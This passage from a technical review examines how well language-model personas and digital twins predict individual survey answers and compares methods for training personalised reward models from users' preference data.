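The profile predicts only 19.2% of the variation in real people's answers. The square root of 0.192 is about 0.44, which is why that number appears twice. A linear formula using these attributes can reach roughly 0.44 at best, and both models fall well short of that.

The models fall short of the regression because their estimates of the typical answer are partly wrong. If a model's answer depends on the profile alone, its correlation with the person's answer should be close to the model's correlation with the typical answer multiplied by the typical answer's correlation with the person's. This gives 0.59 × 0.44, or about 0.26, for Gemini and about 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The measured values are only slightly higher. The regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of real answers to the same questions.

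### How strongly the persona fixes the answer

Suchecki and Florès call their main finding over-determination: the profile determines the synthetic answers far more than it determines real ones. To compare the two on one scale, they multiplied the share of variation that the profile predicts, $R^2$, by the spread of the answers relative to the human spread:

$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{synthetic answers})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{human answers})}.$$

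This comes to 0.192 for real people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The profile leaves 0.808 unexplained for people but only 0.255 and 0.147 for the models. Some of the unexplained variation in people's answers is noise, because people answer carelessly or change their minds. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the gap.

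The models give great weight to whichever attribute is closest in meaning to the question. When asked about personal responsibility for climate change, GPT-5-mini relied mostly on the rating for caring for nature, which accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in its answers. Among real people, that rating accounted for 25%, less than their country of residence did. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between profiles produced more variation in both models' answers than real people showed in total. Suchecki and Florès always put the value ratings last in the prompt, just before the question, so position may explain part of this.

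The simulated answers to different questions are also too closely correlated. The participation ratio measures how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For 15 questions, it ranges from 1, if all the answers rise and fall together, to 15, if they are unrelated. Real people's answers score 9.67, Gemini's 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31. A synthetic Dana who values equality is likely to favour redistribution, welcome immigrants and trust strangers, while real people combine these views more freely.

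Asking one synthetic respondent the same question ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten people, because repetition recovers little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put every question to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the profiles. About 70% of the pairs of answers were identical, and the variation between runs was 12% of the variation in real people's answers that the profile leaves unexplained.

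They also withheld, for each question, the three attributes that had influenced GPT-5-mini most, which cut the explained variance from 0.427 to 0.230 in a sample of 1,000 profiles. The other 28 attributes then influenced the answers more, but they made up for less than a fifth of the loss. The answers became more uniform, with the share of the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. A user could not tell from these one-line answers that the model had less information.

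### Why averages can look right

Averaging hides the synthetic respondents' failure to match individuals. In the ten-person example, the model's answer is too high for the person who said 1 and too low for the one who said 8, and the errors cancel. A pollster comparing age groups could therefore get the right ranking from respondents who resemble nobody in particular. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly reports that giving a model personal information clearly improved its match with the overall distribution of answers, while its exact matches with individuals improved but remained limited.

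The errors cancel only if the model gets the typical answer right. In the European data, the average synthetic answer differed from the human average by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. About 33% of real participants were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. More than half of the real participants were hardly or not at all interested, but each model gave those answers less than 8% of the time.

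These shifts also limit the claim that synthetic answers are closer to the typical answer than real ones are. The average squared distance from the typical answer, in units of human variance, was 0.808 for real people, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini. The models' distances fell clearly below the human figure, to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini, only after Suchecki and Florès subtracted each model's average error on each question. The models reproduce part of the pattern of differences between profiles, but their average answers are often wrong.

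### Does more personal data help?

Most of what sets Dana apart from others with her profile isn't in a list of 31 attributes, so the obvious remedy is to add more. A model that imitates one real person from a large record of their answers is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected such records from 2,058 Americans, who answered 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers held back 88 of the questions, put each person's answers to the rest in a prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini predict the missing answers. The twins scored 71.7%. People who answered the same questions again some weeks later scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers by the same measure.

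The extra detail may have contributed little to that score. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis of these twins by Florès, who founded a company that offers synthetic samples. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a much larger test, in which people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and their twins answered the same new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises its results over 164 outcomes. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information at all. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated was about 0.2.

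Interviews gave a very different result. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Kinzinger and Hartmann quote normalised accuracies from an earlier version of the study: 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics. To normalise each score, the researchers divided it by how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives raw accuracies of 69.4%, 72.8% and 60.4%, in the same order.

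### Why the two projects disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Park and colleagues count an answer to the General Social Survey as right only if it matches exactly. On questions with a scale, Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses. If Dana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 scores 0 under the first rule and 0.83 under the second. Partial credit raises the score of a random guesser, so scores better than chance fall within a narrower range.

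| | General Social Survey, exact match | Twin-2K-500, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 59.2% |
| Richest prompt / full-text prompt | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| People repeating their own answers | 79.5% | 81.7% |

Dividing each score by the human repeat score makes the two projects look more alike than they are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites 86% for the interview agents and 87.7% for the Twin-2K-500 twins one after the other, but on Twin-2K-500 a random guesser would score 72% after the same division. A more informative measure is how far each method gets from random guessing towards the human repeat score. By that measure, the interview-and-survey prompt covers 85% of the distance, demographics 57%, and the Twin-2K-500 prompt 56%.

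The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because Kinzinger and Hartmann also gave partial credit and found that more data helped. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the prompts included more data, with smaller gains towards the end. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the large test of the Twin-2K-500 twins.

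The subject of the questions seems to matter more. Park and colleagues gave the same participants personality tests and economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and survey answers raised the correlation with personality scores from 0.73 to 0.86, but they didn't help on the games. The average error there was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with all the data, while predicting the sample's average for everyone gives 0.28.

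The held-back questions in Twin-2K-500 are closer to those games. Many come from classic experiments on biased reasoning, and the rest ask whether the person would buy various products at a given price. The twins often answered more rationally than the people they imitated. When offered a vaccine with a 5% chance of death against a flu with a 10% chance, about 45% of the participants refused, but only 4% of the twins did. In a task about guessing probabilities, every twin chose the best strategy, compared with only about 30% of people. Personal details have little effect on questions where the model gives nearly every twin the textbook answer.

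The interview format seems to matter less than one might expect. Survey answers alone gave 69.3% accuracy on the General Social Survey, about the same as interviews alone, and cutting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. But the transcripts directly contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A two-hour interview about Dana's life would reveal a lot about her religion and politics, but probably not whether she would pay $9.43 for thirty pouches of juice, one of the choices in Twin-2K-500.

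In Park and colleagues' data on attitudes, over-determination shrinks as the prompt gains personal information. With demographics only, the simulated answers agreed with those of a model told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person's answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. The spread of the answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and answers to different questions became less tightly linked, although they were still more tightly linked than people's answers. Suchecki and Florès suggest that over-determination doesn't shrink with more personal information, but their evidence on that point concerns accuracy on Twin-2K-500.

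### Selecting and arranging past answers

A shorter prompt could beat a full record if relevance matters more than volume, but shortening alone isn't enough. When Toubia and colleagues replaced the full answers with a summary, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Kinzinger and Hartmann's fullest prompts also worked better as a raw list of questions and answers than as a narrative.

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's record into background, way of making decisions, and preferences. For 100 people from Twin-2K-500, this raised accuracy over the raw transcript by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the benefit came from the preferences section, which includes budgets and attitudes to risk. The gain depends largely on the shopping questions, which make up a third of the scored items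 but only one of the 17 tasks. If every task counts equally, only the gain with GPT-5.4-mini remains statistically significant.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, a companion study by Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), searched for the few answers that predict purchases. A model proposed six traits that might matter, and the researchers kept the two that improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. These traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, together drew on only seven survey questions. The prompt also contained a rule for when to apply each trait. On 30 new people and 20 new products, accuracy with GPT-5.4-nano rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. When scored against the answers people gave the second time, it rose from 55.8% to 62.6%.

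Both prompts drew on the same personal record, so the improvement came from choosing the evidence and explaining how to use it. But the search also used 20 other people's purchase decisions, which the plain prompt did not. An accuracy of 62% is still weak, because the questions were yes-or-no and people repeated their own answers 85% of the time.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Another approach is to correct the model's output and leave the prompt unchanged. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a twin can be wrong about its person and still reflect how answers to different questions are related. In a first, illustrative test, they gave GPT-4.1-mini each of 500 users' ratings of one set of films and had it predict that user's ratings of 250 others. They then treated each of the 250 in turn as a new film that no real user had rated.

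To predict the ratings of a new film, the researchers first fitted a regression to the *twins*, which estimates a twin's rating of that film from its ratings of the other 249. They then applied the same weights to the real users' ratings:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{249} w_j\, y_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is user $i$'s real rating of film $j$, measured relative to other users' ratings of it, and the weights $w_j$ come entirely from the twins. If twins that rate slow crime dramas highly also rate the new film highly, the method predicts that real fans of slow crime dramas will like it too, even if the twins rate every film a star too high.

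The twins' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding the users' ratings of the other 249 films to the prompt raised this to 0.406, while the regression reached 0.516 with the same ratings. More personal data did help in this case, but it raised the correlation nearly three times as much through the regression as through the prompt. The regression needs the person's real answers to many related questions, and it assumes that answers to different questions are correlated in roughly the same way among twins as among people. The low participation ratios in the European study are a reason to be cautious about this assumption in attitude surveys.

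### Training on other people's answers

Fan and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can do worse than plain prompting, citing *Twin-2K-500*. In that paper, Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 samples and scored 69.6%, compared with 71.7% for the same model with a plain text prompt. They describe the fine-tuning as preliminary, and some changes to the prompt produced differences at least as large as this 2.1-point gap. Their other approaches scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

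Park and colleagues found the opposite. They used supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, to train an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. Accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the 72.8% of the prompted Claude Opus 5.5. A version trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed information about each person as well as on training.

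Training did not improve results on every measure. On personality, the fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.84 was about the same as the prompted model's 0.86. On the economic games, its average error was smaller, 0.24 compared with 0.29, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The fine-tuned model had also learned from other people's answers to the test questions, which a researcher with a new question would not have. Decision trees, a much simpler method, were trained on the same kind of data. Using demographics and survey answers, they scored 72.6% on the General Social Survey, almost the same as the prompted Claude Opus 5.5.

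## Training reward models for individual users

To serve Dana, an assistant needs to predict which of two replies she would prefer. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for everyone, so a personal one needs to take the user into account. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on the same three datasets. Six of them personalise. The other two, an off-the-shelf reward model and one trained on everybody's pooled choices, ignore the user and serve as baselines.

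### Six ways to represent a user

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's preference pairs. This keeps other people's tastes from distorting the model, but it also means the model can't learn anything from their data. The opposite design trains one model on everyone's pairs and puts a label such as "user 3" before each prompt. The label doesn't describe the user's tastes, so the model has to learn them from the pairs.

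A third design, which Dong and colleagues call Personalized RM, replaces the label with a user embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts for each person. It also makes the model predict every choice twice, once for the actual user $u$ and once for a generic user $u_0$:

$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u) - (1-\alpha)\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u_0).$$

Here $y_w \succ y_l$ means the user prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The model learns what people tend to agree on through the generic term, so the embedding can capture how one person differs.

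All three designs need the user's pairs during training. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, can also handle newcomers. An encoder network turns a few of a person's labelled pairs, $D_u$, into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarises their taste. The reward model then scores responses with $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

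$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the distribution close to a common starting point, $p(z)$, so that a few pairs can't push it to an extreme. VPL needs only ordinary preference data and a record of which pairs came from the same person. The width of the distribution indicates how uncertain the model is about a user, and Poddar and colleagues used it to choose which question to ask next.

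*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces GPO, which adds a small separate network to the language model. Each training step randomly splits one group's data into context points, whose preferences are given to the network, and target points, whose preferences it must predict. After many steps with different groups, the network has learned to predict preferences from a few examples. A new user's pairs are then supplied as context, and no weights change. Dong and colleagues applied the method to individuals.

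The paper's sixth method is three-shot in-context steering. For each new question, a program retrieves the user's three most similar past questions, puts the user's choices on them into the prompt, and asks a language model which response the user would prefer.

Dong and colleagues did not test PAL, which Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, built on an older idea from psychology: each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. PAL doesn't learn every ideal point from scratch. It learns a few prototypes, $p_1, \dots, p_K$, shared by everyone, and places each user at a weighted average of them:

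$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1.$$

Suppose party plans range from 0, a bare list, to 10, a minute-by-minute schedule, and the prototypes sit at 1 and 9. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, Dana's ideal point is 3. She should prefer a plan at 2 to a plan at 7, because the squared distances are 1 and 16. The real model makes the same calculation in many dimensions, after a learned transformation of the text. A new user needs only a new set of weights, which can be learned from little data. However, an ideal point always lies between the prototypes, so the model in this example can't represent someone whose ideal plan is barer than 1.

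### Room for personalisation

Personal reward models can help only where people disagree, and only as far as each person is consistent. A pooled model already predicts the choice when everyone prefers the same reply, and no model can reliably predict a user who would choose differently tomorrow. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the user's own consistency.

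The datasets differ widely in how they represent users. P-SOUPS has six simulated users, defined by opposing preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. PersonalLLM has eight, each an existing reward model whose scores stand in for a person's taste. Only Reddit TL;DR records human choices, made by five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
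|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 real |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often the majority's choice matches a given user's | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

Simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, so on P-SOUPS personalisation could gain 41 to 49 percentage points over a perfect model of the majority. On PersonalLLM, the possible gain varies widely between users, as one agrees with the majority 93% of the time and another only 33%. For the human annotators, Dong and colleagues assume that consistency is at most about 90%, which leaves a possible gain of between 3 and 9 points. They take that ceiling from research on questionnaires because the dataset has no repeated choices from which to measure consistency.

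### How the eight methods compared

Dong and colleagues trained their reward models from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that is far weaker than current ones. The table shows how often each method picked the response the user preferred, using the largest training set for each dataset. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
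| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Three retrieved examples in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| User label | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One model per person | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The choice of method matters a great deal when users disagree strongly. Dong and colleagues report a gap of up to 36% on P-SOUPS between learned user embeddings and plain user labels. Both methods used the same preference pairs and the same information about who chose what. The model with plain labels did not learn to connect a label to a user's preferences, and adding more data didn't help.

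On TL;DR, the best method beat the pooled model by only four points, about as expected given the small room for personalisation. A perfect model of the majority would match these annotators at least 81% of the time, but the pooled model matched them 64% of the time. Most of its errors therefore come from predicting the majority poorly, and improving the pooled model could help more than any amount of personalisation.

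The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 pairs on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the learned embedding 55%. By 10,000 pairs, the embedding had overtaken them, with 83% against 79%. Sharing data across users apparently helps only after the model has learned to tell the users apart.

Average accuracy doesn't show how well a method works for the user with the most unusual taste. For the PersonalLLM user who usually opposes the majority, the pooled model was right 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate model for this user was right 71% of the time. The learned embedding, which had the best average, reached only 57%, probably because its generic term pulls its predictions for every user towards the majority's preferences. VPL's accuracy was identical, to two decimal places, to the pooled model's for all eight users. Either its user variable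 had no effect in this test or the published table contains an error.

Retrieval performed no better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model, and retrieval also supplied only three examples. Their comparison is good evidence about ways of training a reward model, but it shows little about what a prompt can do with a current model. Some later work also uses small models. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares personal reward models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, again on simulated users.

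### A new user with 30 pairs

Few people will label thousands of pairs for an assistant, so Dong and colleagues tested new PersonalLLM users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 labeled pairs. A model trained on all 100,000 of such a user's pairs scored 85%, which is the ceiling for comparison.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
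| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Fine-tuning the pooled model on a new user's pairs made it slightly worse, even with 300 pairs, while GPO came within two points of the ceiling with 30. GPO trains its weights in advance on other users and takes the new user's pairs as context, so it combines the two approaches compared in this report. But its success may depend on new users resembling those it trained on. PersonalLLM simulates users' tastes with reward models that are all of a similar kind, and on P-SOUPS, where users want opposite things, GPO never did better than chance.

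### The personalization tax

Training a reward model to fit one person's taste may make it worse at judging other things. To test this, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and correct responses, trained it further on their datasets, and evaluated it on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is clearly better. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, which they call a "personalization tax". An assistant trained with such a reward model could become less safe even if no user asked for that.

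Their detailed results suggest that the name is misleading. Before the extra training, the model was right on 92% of the safety pairs, 84% of the reasoning pairs and 96% of the ordinary chat pairs. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate personal models averaged 82%, 77% and 76%. The pooled model, which involves no personalisation, fell further, to 70%, 58% and 65%. The pattern was the same on PersonalLLM, with smaller losses. On TL;DR, the personal models lost no accuracy on any of the three types of pair.

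Most of the drop in performance seems to come from further training on narrow data. Pooling users' data makes the drop worse when users contradict each other, because their conflicting labels amount to noise. In these tests, personal models did better than pooled ones but still worse than the model they started from. A fairer test of how much personalisation itself lowers performance would compare each personal model with one trained on the same number of consistent but impersonal choices.

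### Fewer than 100 choices

If users supply little data, one remedy is to learn fewer numbers about each of them. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, reduce a person's taste to 20 weights. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking a favourite among several responses. GPT-4o first reads the questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small language model then rates every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. If it gives a 40% probability to a 3 and 60% to a 4, the rating is 3.6. The reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum of these ratings,

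$$R_u(q, r) = \sum_{f=1}^{20} \lambda_{u,f}\, \phi_f(q, r),$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the response and $\phi_f$ the rating on feature $f$. Only the weights $\lambda_{u,f}$ depend on the user. Finding the best ones is a convex problem, meaning that there are no false optima to get stuck in, and for eight users it took seconds on an ordinary processor.

Thonet and colleagues built two datasets for FaST. In DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in a situation from a role-playing game. In ELIP, eight users with different tastes in expertise, length and tone each choose one of four explanations. GPT-4o made all the choices. With 64 training questions per character in DnD, FaST predicted 69.4% of the choices, compared with 63.9% for a fully trained reward model. With 50 questions per user in ELIP, FaST predicted 75.3% and the reward model 72.0%. FaST kept its accuracy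 in ELIP with as few as 16 questions.

A prompt containing all of a user's training examples did far worse at this task, scoring 45.5% in DnD and 30.0% in ELIP, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% for guessing. The results differ when the model has to write a reply instead of picking one. The next table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's replies to those of the same Llama 3.2 3B without steering, averaged over both datasets.

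| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Retrieved similar examples in the prompt | 66.3% |
| All examples in the prompt | 70.0% |
| All examples, with the model first describing the user | 74.8% |
| Fully trained reward model, best variant | 74.2% |
| DPO on the user's choices | 75.3% |
| FaST, best variant | 77.8% |

The prompt that did poorly when the model picked a reply won 70.0% of these comparisons when the model wrote one. Having the model describe the user first raised this to 74.8%, three points behind the best variant of FaST. Thonet and colleagues suspect that choosing an option by its number is an unnatural task for a language model. If they are right, Dong and colleagues' retrieval result also understates in-context steering, because it also measures only how well the model picks a reply.

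One of the DnD characters, a half-orc barbarian named Grog, shows the benefit of the feature weights. He prefers direct and aggressive actions, but most of the options GPT-4o wrote for him were too polite. The judge rated even the ones he chose at only 2.9 out of 5 for fit. Training the model to copy those choices would have kept its replies polite. FaST instead used them to learn which features he preferred, then trained the model to express those features more strongly, and its replies scored 3.3.

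Some methods instead use additional evidence about a user. *PerSPL* (2026) uses responses that the person never compared with others, and has the model predict the missing labels. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranking model received only a profile of the user's content and no preference labels. It matched VPL on the XRec benchmark, although VPL had labelled pairs from every user. GPO scored only slightly higher than either.

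### Learning where to start

Meta-learning, which GPO uses to train a network that reads examples, can also prepare a model for quick weight updates. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions. Every user starts from the same initial weights, $w_0$, and takes one training step on a few of their own pairs. The method then tests the adjusted weights on the user's remaining pairs and changes $w_0$ so that a single step will work better for the next user. Training therefore looks for the best starting point for adaptation, which may differ from the best weights for the average user. Users whose preferences the model still predicts badly after the step have more influence on $w_0$.

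Cai and colleagues also tested the method on real people's choices, where the gains were small. On PRISM, a dataset with about six conversations per person, its accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 64.4% for a pooled model built on the same embeddings. On TL;DR, with 40 annotators and 100 pairs from each annotator in the training set, it scored 68.8% against 67.8%. VPL, GPO and PAL did no better than the pooled model on PRISM. The starting point that meta-learning provides still matters. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model.

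The method was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it served worst. Some of these users will be in that group by chance, because there were so few conversations to test on. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends the weighted-sum idea by separating preferences the population shares from those particular to one person. It predicts choices more accurately than LoRe, an earlier method that mixed the two.

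A system that can ask users questions can also learn more from each label by choosing which responses to compare. Suppose Dana has repeatedly accepted a slightly less complete plan because it was much clearer. Another pair offering the same trade-off would teach the system nothing new. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, have a cheap model rate responses on five qualities, including clarity and completeness. They discard responses that the user's past choices already rule out, then ask about the pair with the sharpest unresolved trade-off. With the same number of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 60.7% on a general benchmark, compared with 59.0% for ordinary DPO on fresh responses. AI judges stood in for the users, and the benchmark favors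 generally good answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works for people with unusual tastes.

### Learning from ordinary conversation

Users already tell assistants what they want, by complaining, rephrasing or asking for a shorter version. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these follow-up messages without any labels or reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only one word. The researchers put the objection into the prompt and recompute how probable each word of the original reply would have been. For the $i$-th word $y_i$ of a reply to prompt $x$, followed by user message $o$, the training signal is

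$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 50% to 5%, then $A_i$ is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. Words that the objection doesn't affect get a signal near zero. An unrelated follow-up, such as a new arithmetic question, changes almost nothing.

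The model can already interpret the complaint when it is in the prompt, and the method turns this in-context steering into weight changes that carry over to later conversations without the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. It matched and sometimes beat the original model with a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt.

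That is the clearest case so far of weight updates from very little data doing at least as well as a prompt, but the setting was favourable. The preferences were simple matters of style, and the same model, Qwen3-8B, simulated the user and judged the results. The prompt also contained only a description, so the test doesn't show how well examples would have done. In another test, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that such quick adaptation is also a risk, because the method can't distinguish a harmless preference from a persistent attempt to talk the model out of its safety training.

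### When training works against the user's taste

Most people leave behind text they have written, not choices between two replies. To apply DPO to such text, developers have to construct the pairs, usually with the person's own writing as the preferred response and the model's as the rejected one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, found that this can make a model worse at imitating the person. They trained Llama 2 7B to write as particular people do, and scored its output by ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words it shares with what the person wrote. For abstracts of academic papers, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.367, and further training with DPO lowered this to 0.249. DPO also lowered the scores for product reviews and news headlines, but not for book reviews.

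Jin and colleagues call the underlying problem gradient misalignment. A gradient is the direction in which training moves the weights. The direction of a DPO step need not be the one that makes the model's typical output more to the user's liking. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the user's true liking for the two responses, and $z$ the margin by which the model already favours the preferred one. If the gradients of different responses are about equally large and nearly at right angles, the improvement from one small step is roughly

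$$\delta \approx C\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(q^+ - q^-),$$

with $C$ a positive constant. A pair whose "preferred" response the user actually likes less has a negative $\delta$, so training on it reduces satisfaction even as the DPO loss improves. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks when the model already ranks the pair correctly. For example, a gap in liking of 0.3 with $z = 2$ contributes about 0.04, while a gap of only 0.15 with $z = -1$ contributes about 0.11, because the model still has that pair the wrong way round.

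To fix this, they generate ten candidates for each prompt with the model, score them all, and train on the pair with the largest value of this expression. ROUGE-1 for abstracts rose to 0.448, and the method also beat plain DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the other three tasks. Some of this gain comes from using ROUGE against the person's real text both to select the training pairs and to score the results.

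The formula also doesn't fully explain why plain DPO failed. A person's own text has the highest possible score, so the gap $q^+ - q^-$ was positive in those pairs too. The approximation is probably inaccurate for text that the model would almost never produce, where DPO's implied rewards are also unreliable. The rejected responses were also easy to recognise as the untrained model's work, so DPO could lower its loss without learning anything about the person. Using other people's book reviews as the rejected responses raised plain DPO's score from 0.332 to 0.360, perhaps because each pair then contrasted two readers.

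Jin and colleagues got their best results from one model shared by all 50 users, with examples of each user's earlier writing in the prompt. Adding a separately trained adapter for each user lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.448 to 0.391 for abstracts and from 0.264 to 0.242 for headlines. They attribute the drop to the small amount of data per user, which makes individual preferences hard to estimate reliably.

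## Prompts and trained models compared on real people's choices

In the comparisons of personal reward models, simulated users made most of the choices, and the only prompted method used three examples and a weak model. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested prompting more fairly in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used both prompts and trained models, on Llama models of three sizes, to predict the choices of several hundred real people. Each test item is a user's question with two replies, and the task is to predict which one the user preferred.

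### Where the choices come from

Their test, PersonalRewardBench, draws on two public datasets. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask whatever they like, read replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. PRISM is a research dataset from 2023 with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Kirk, Liu and colleagues describe its design in *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held several conversations, some about their values or about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening question, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model continued the conversation and offered two versions of every later reply.

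Ryan and colleagues made a preference pair from each combination of two rated replies to the same question, so four replies could give six pairs. They dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings. Much of the remaining data was useless for testing personalisation, because many visitors to Chatbot Arena made only one choice, and some requests, such as sorting a list of numbers, have the same right answer for everyone. They therefore filtered the data in three steps.

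| Pairs left after each step (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

In the last step, five language models judged each pair, and Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. The median user has 7 pairs in the filtered Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. The earliest 70% of a user's pairs are for learning about that user, and the last 30% are for testing. A typical Chatbot Arena user therefore has about five pairs for learning and two for testing.

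### Guessing why someone chose

If Dana preferred a party plan with charades to one with a cocktail hour, she may like games, avoid alcohol or want a shorter plan. SynthesizeMe has a language model test such explanations and builds a prompt from the ones that work.

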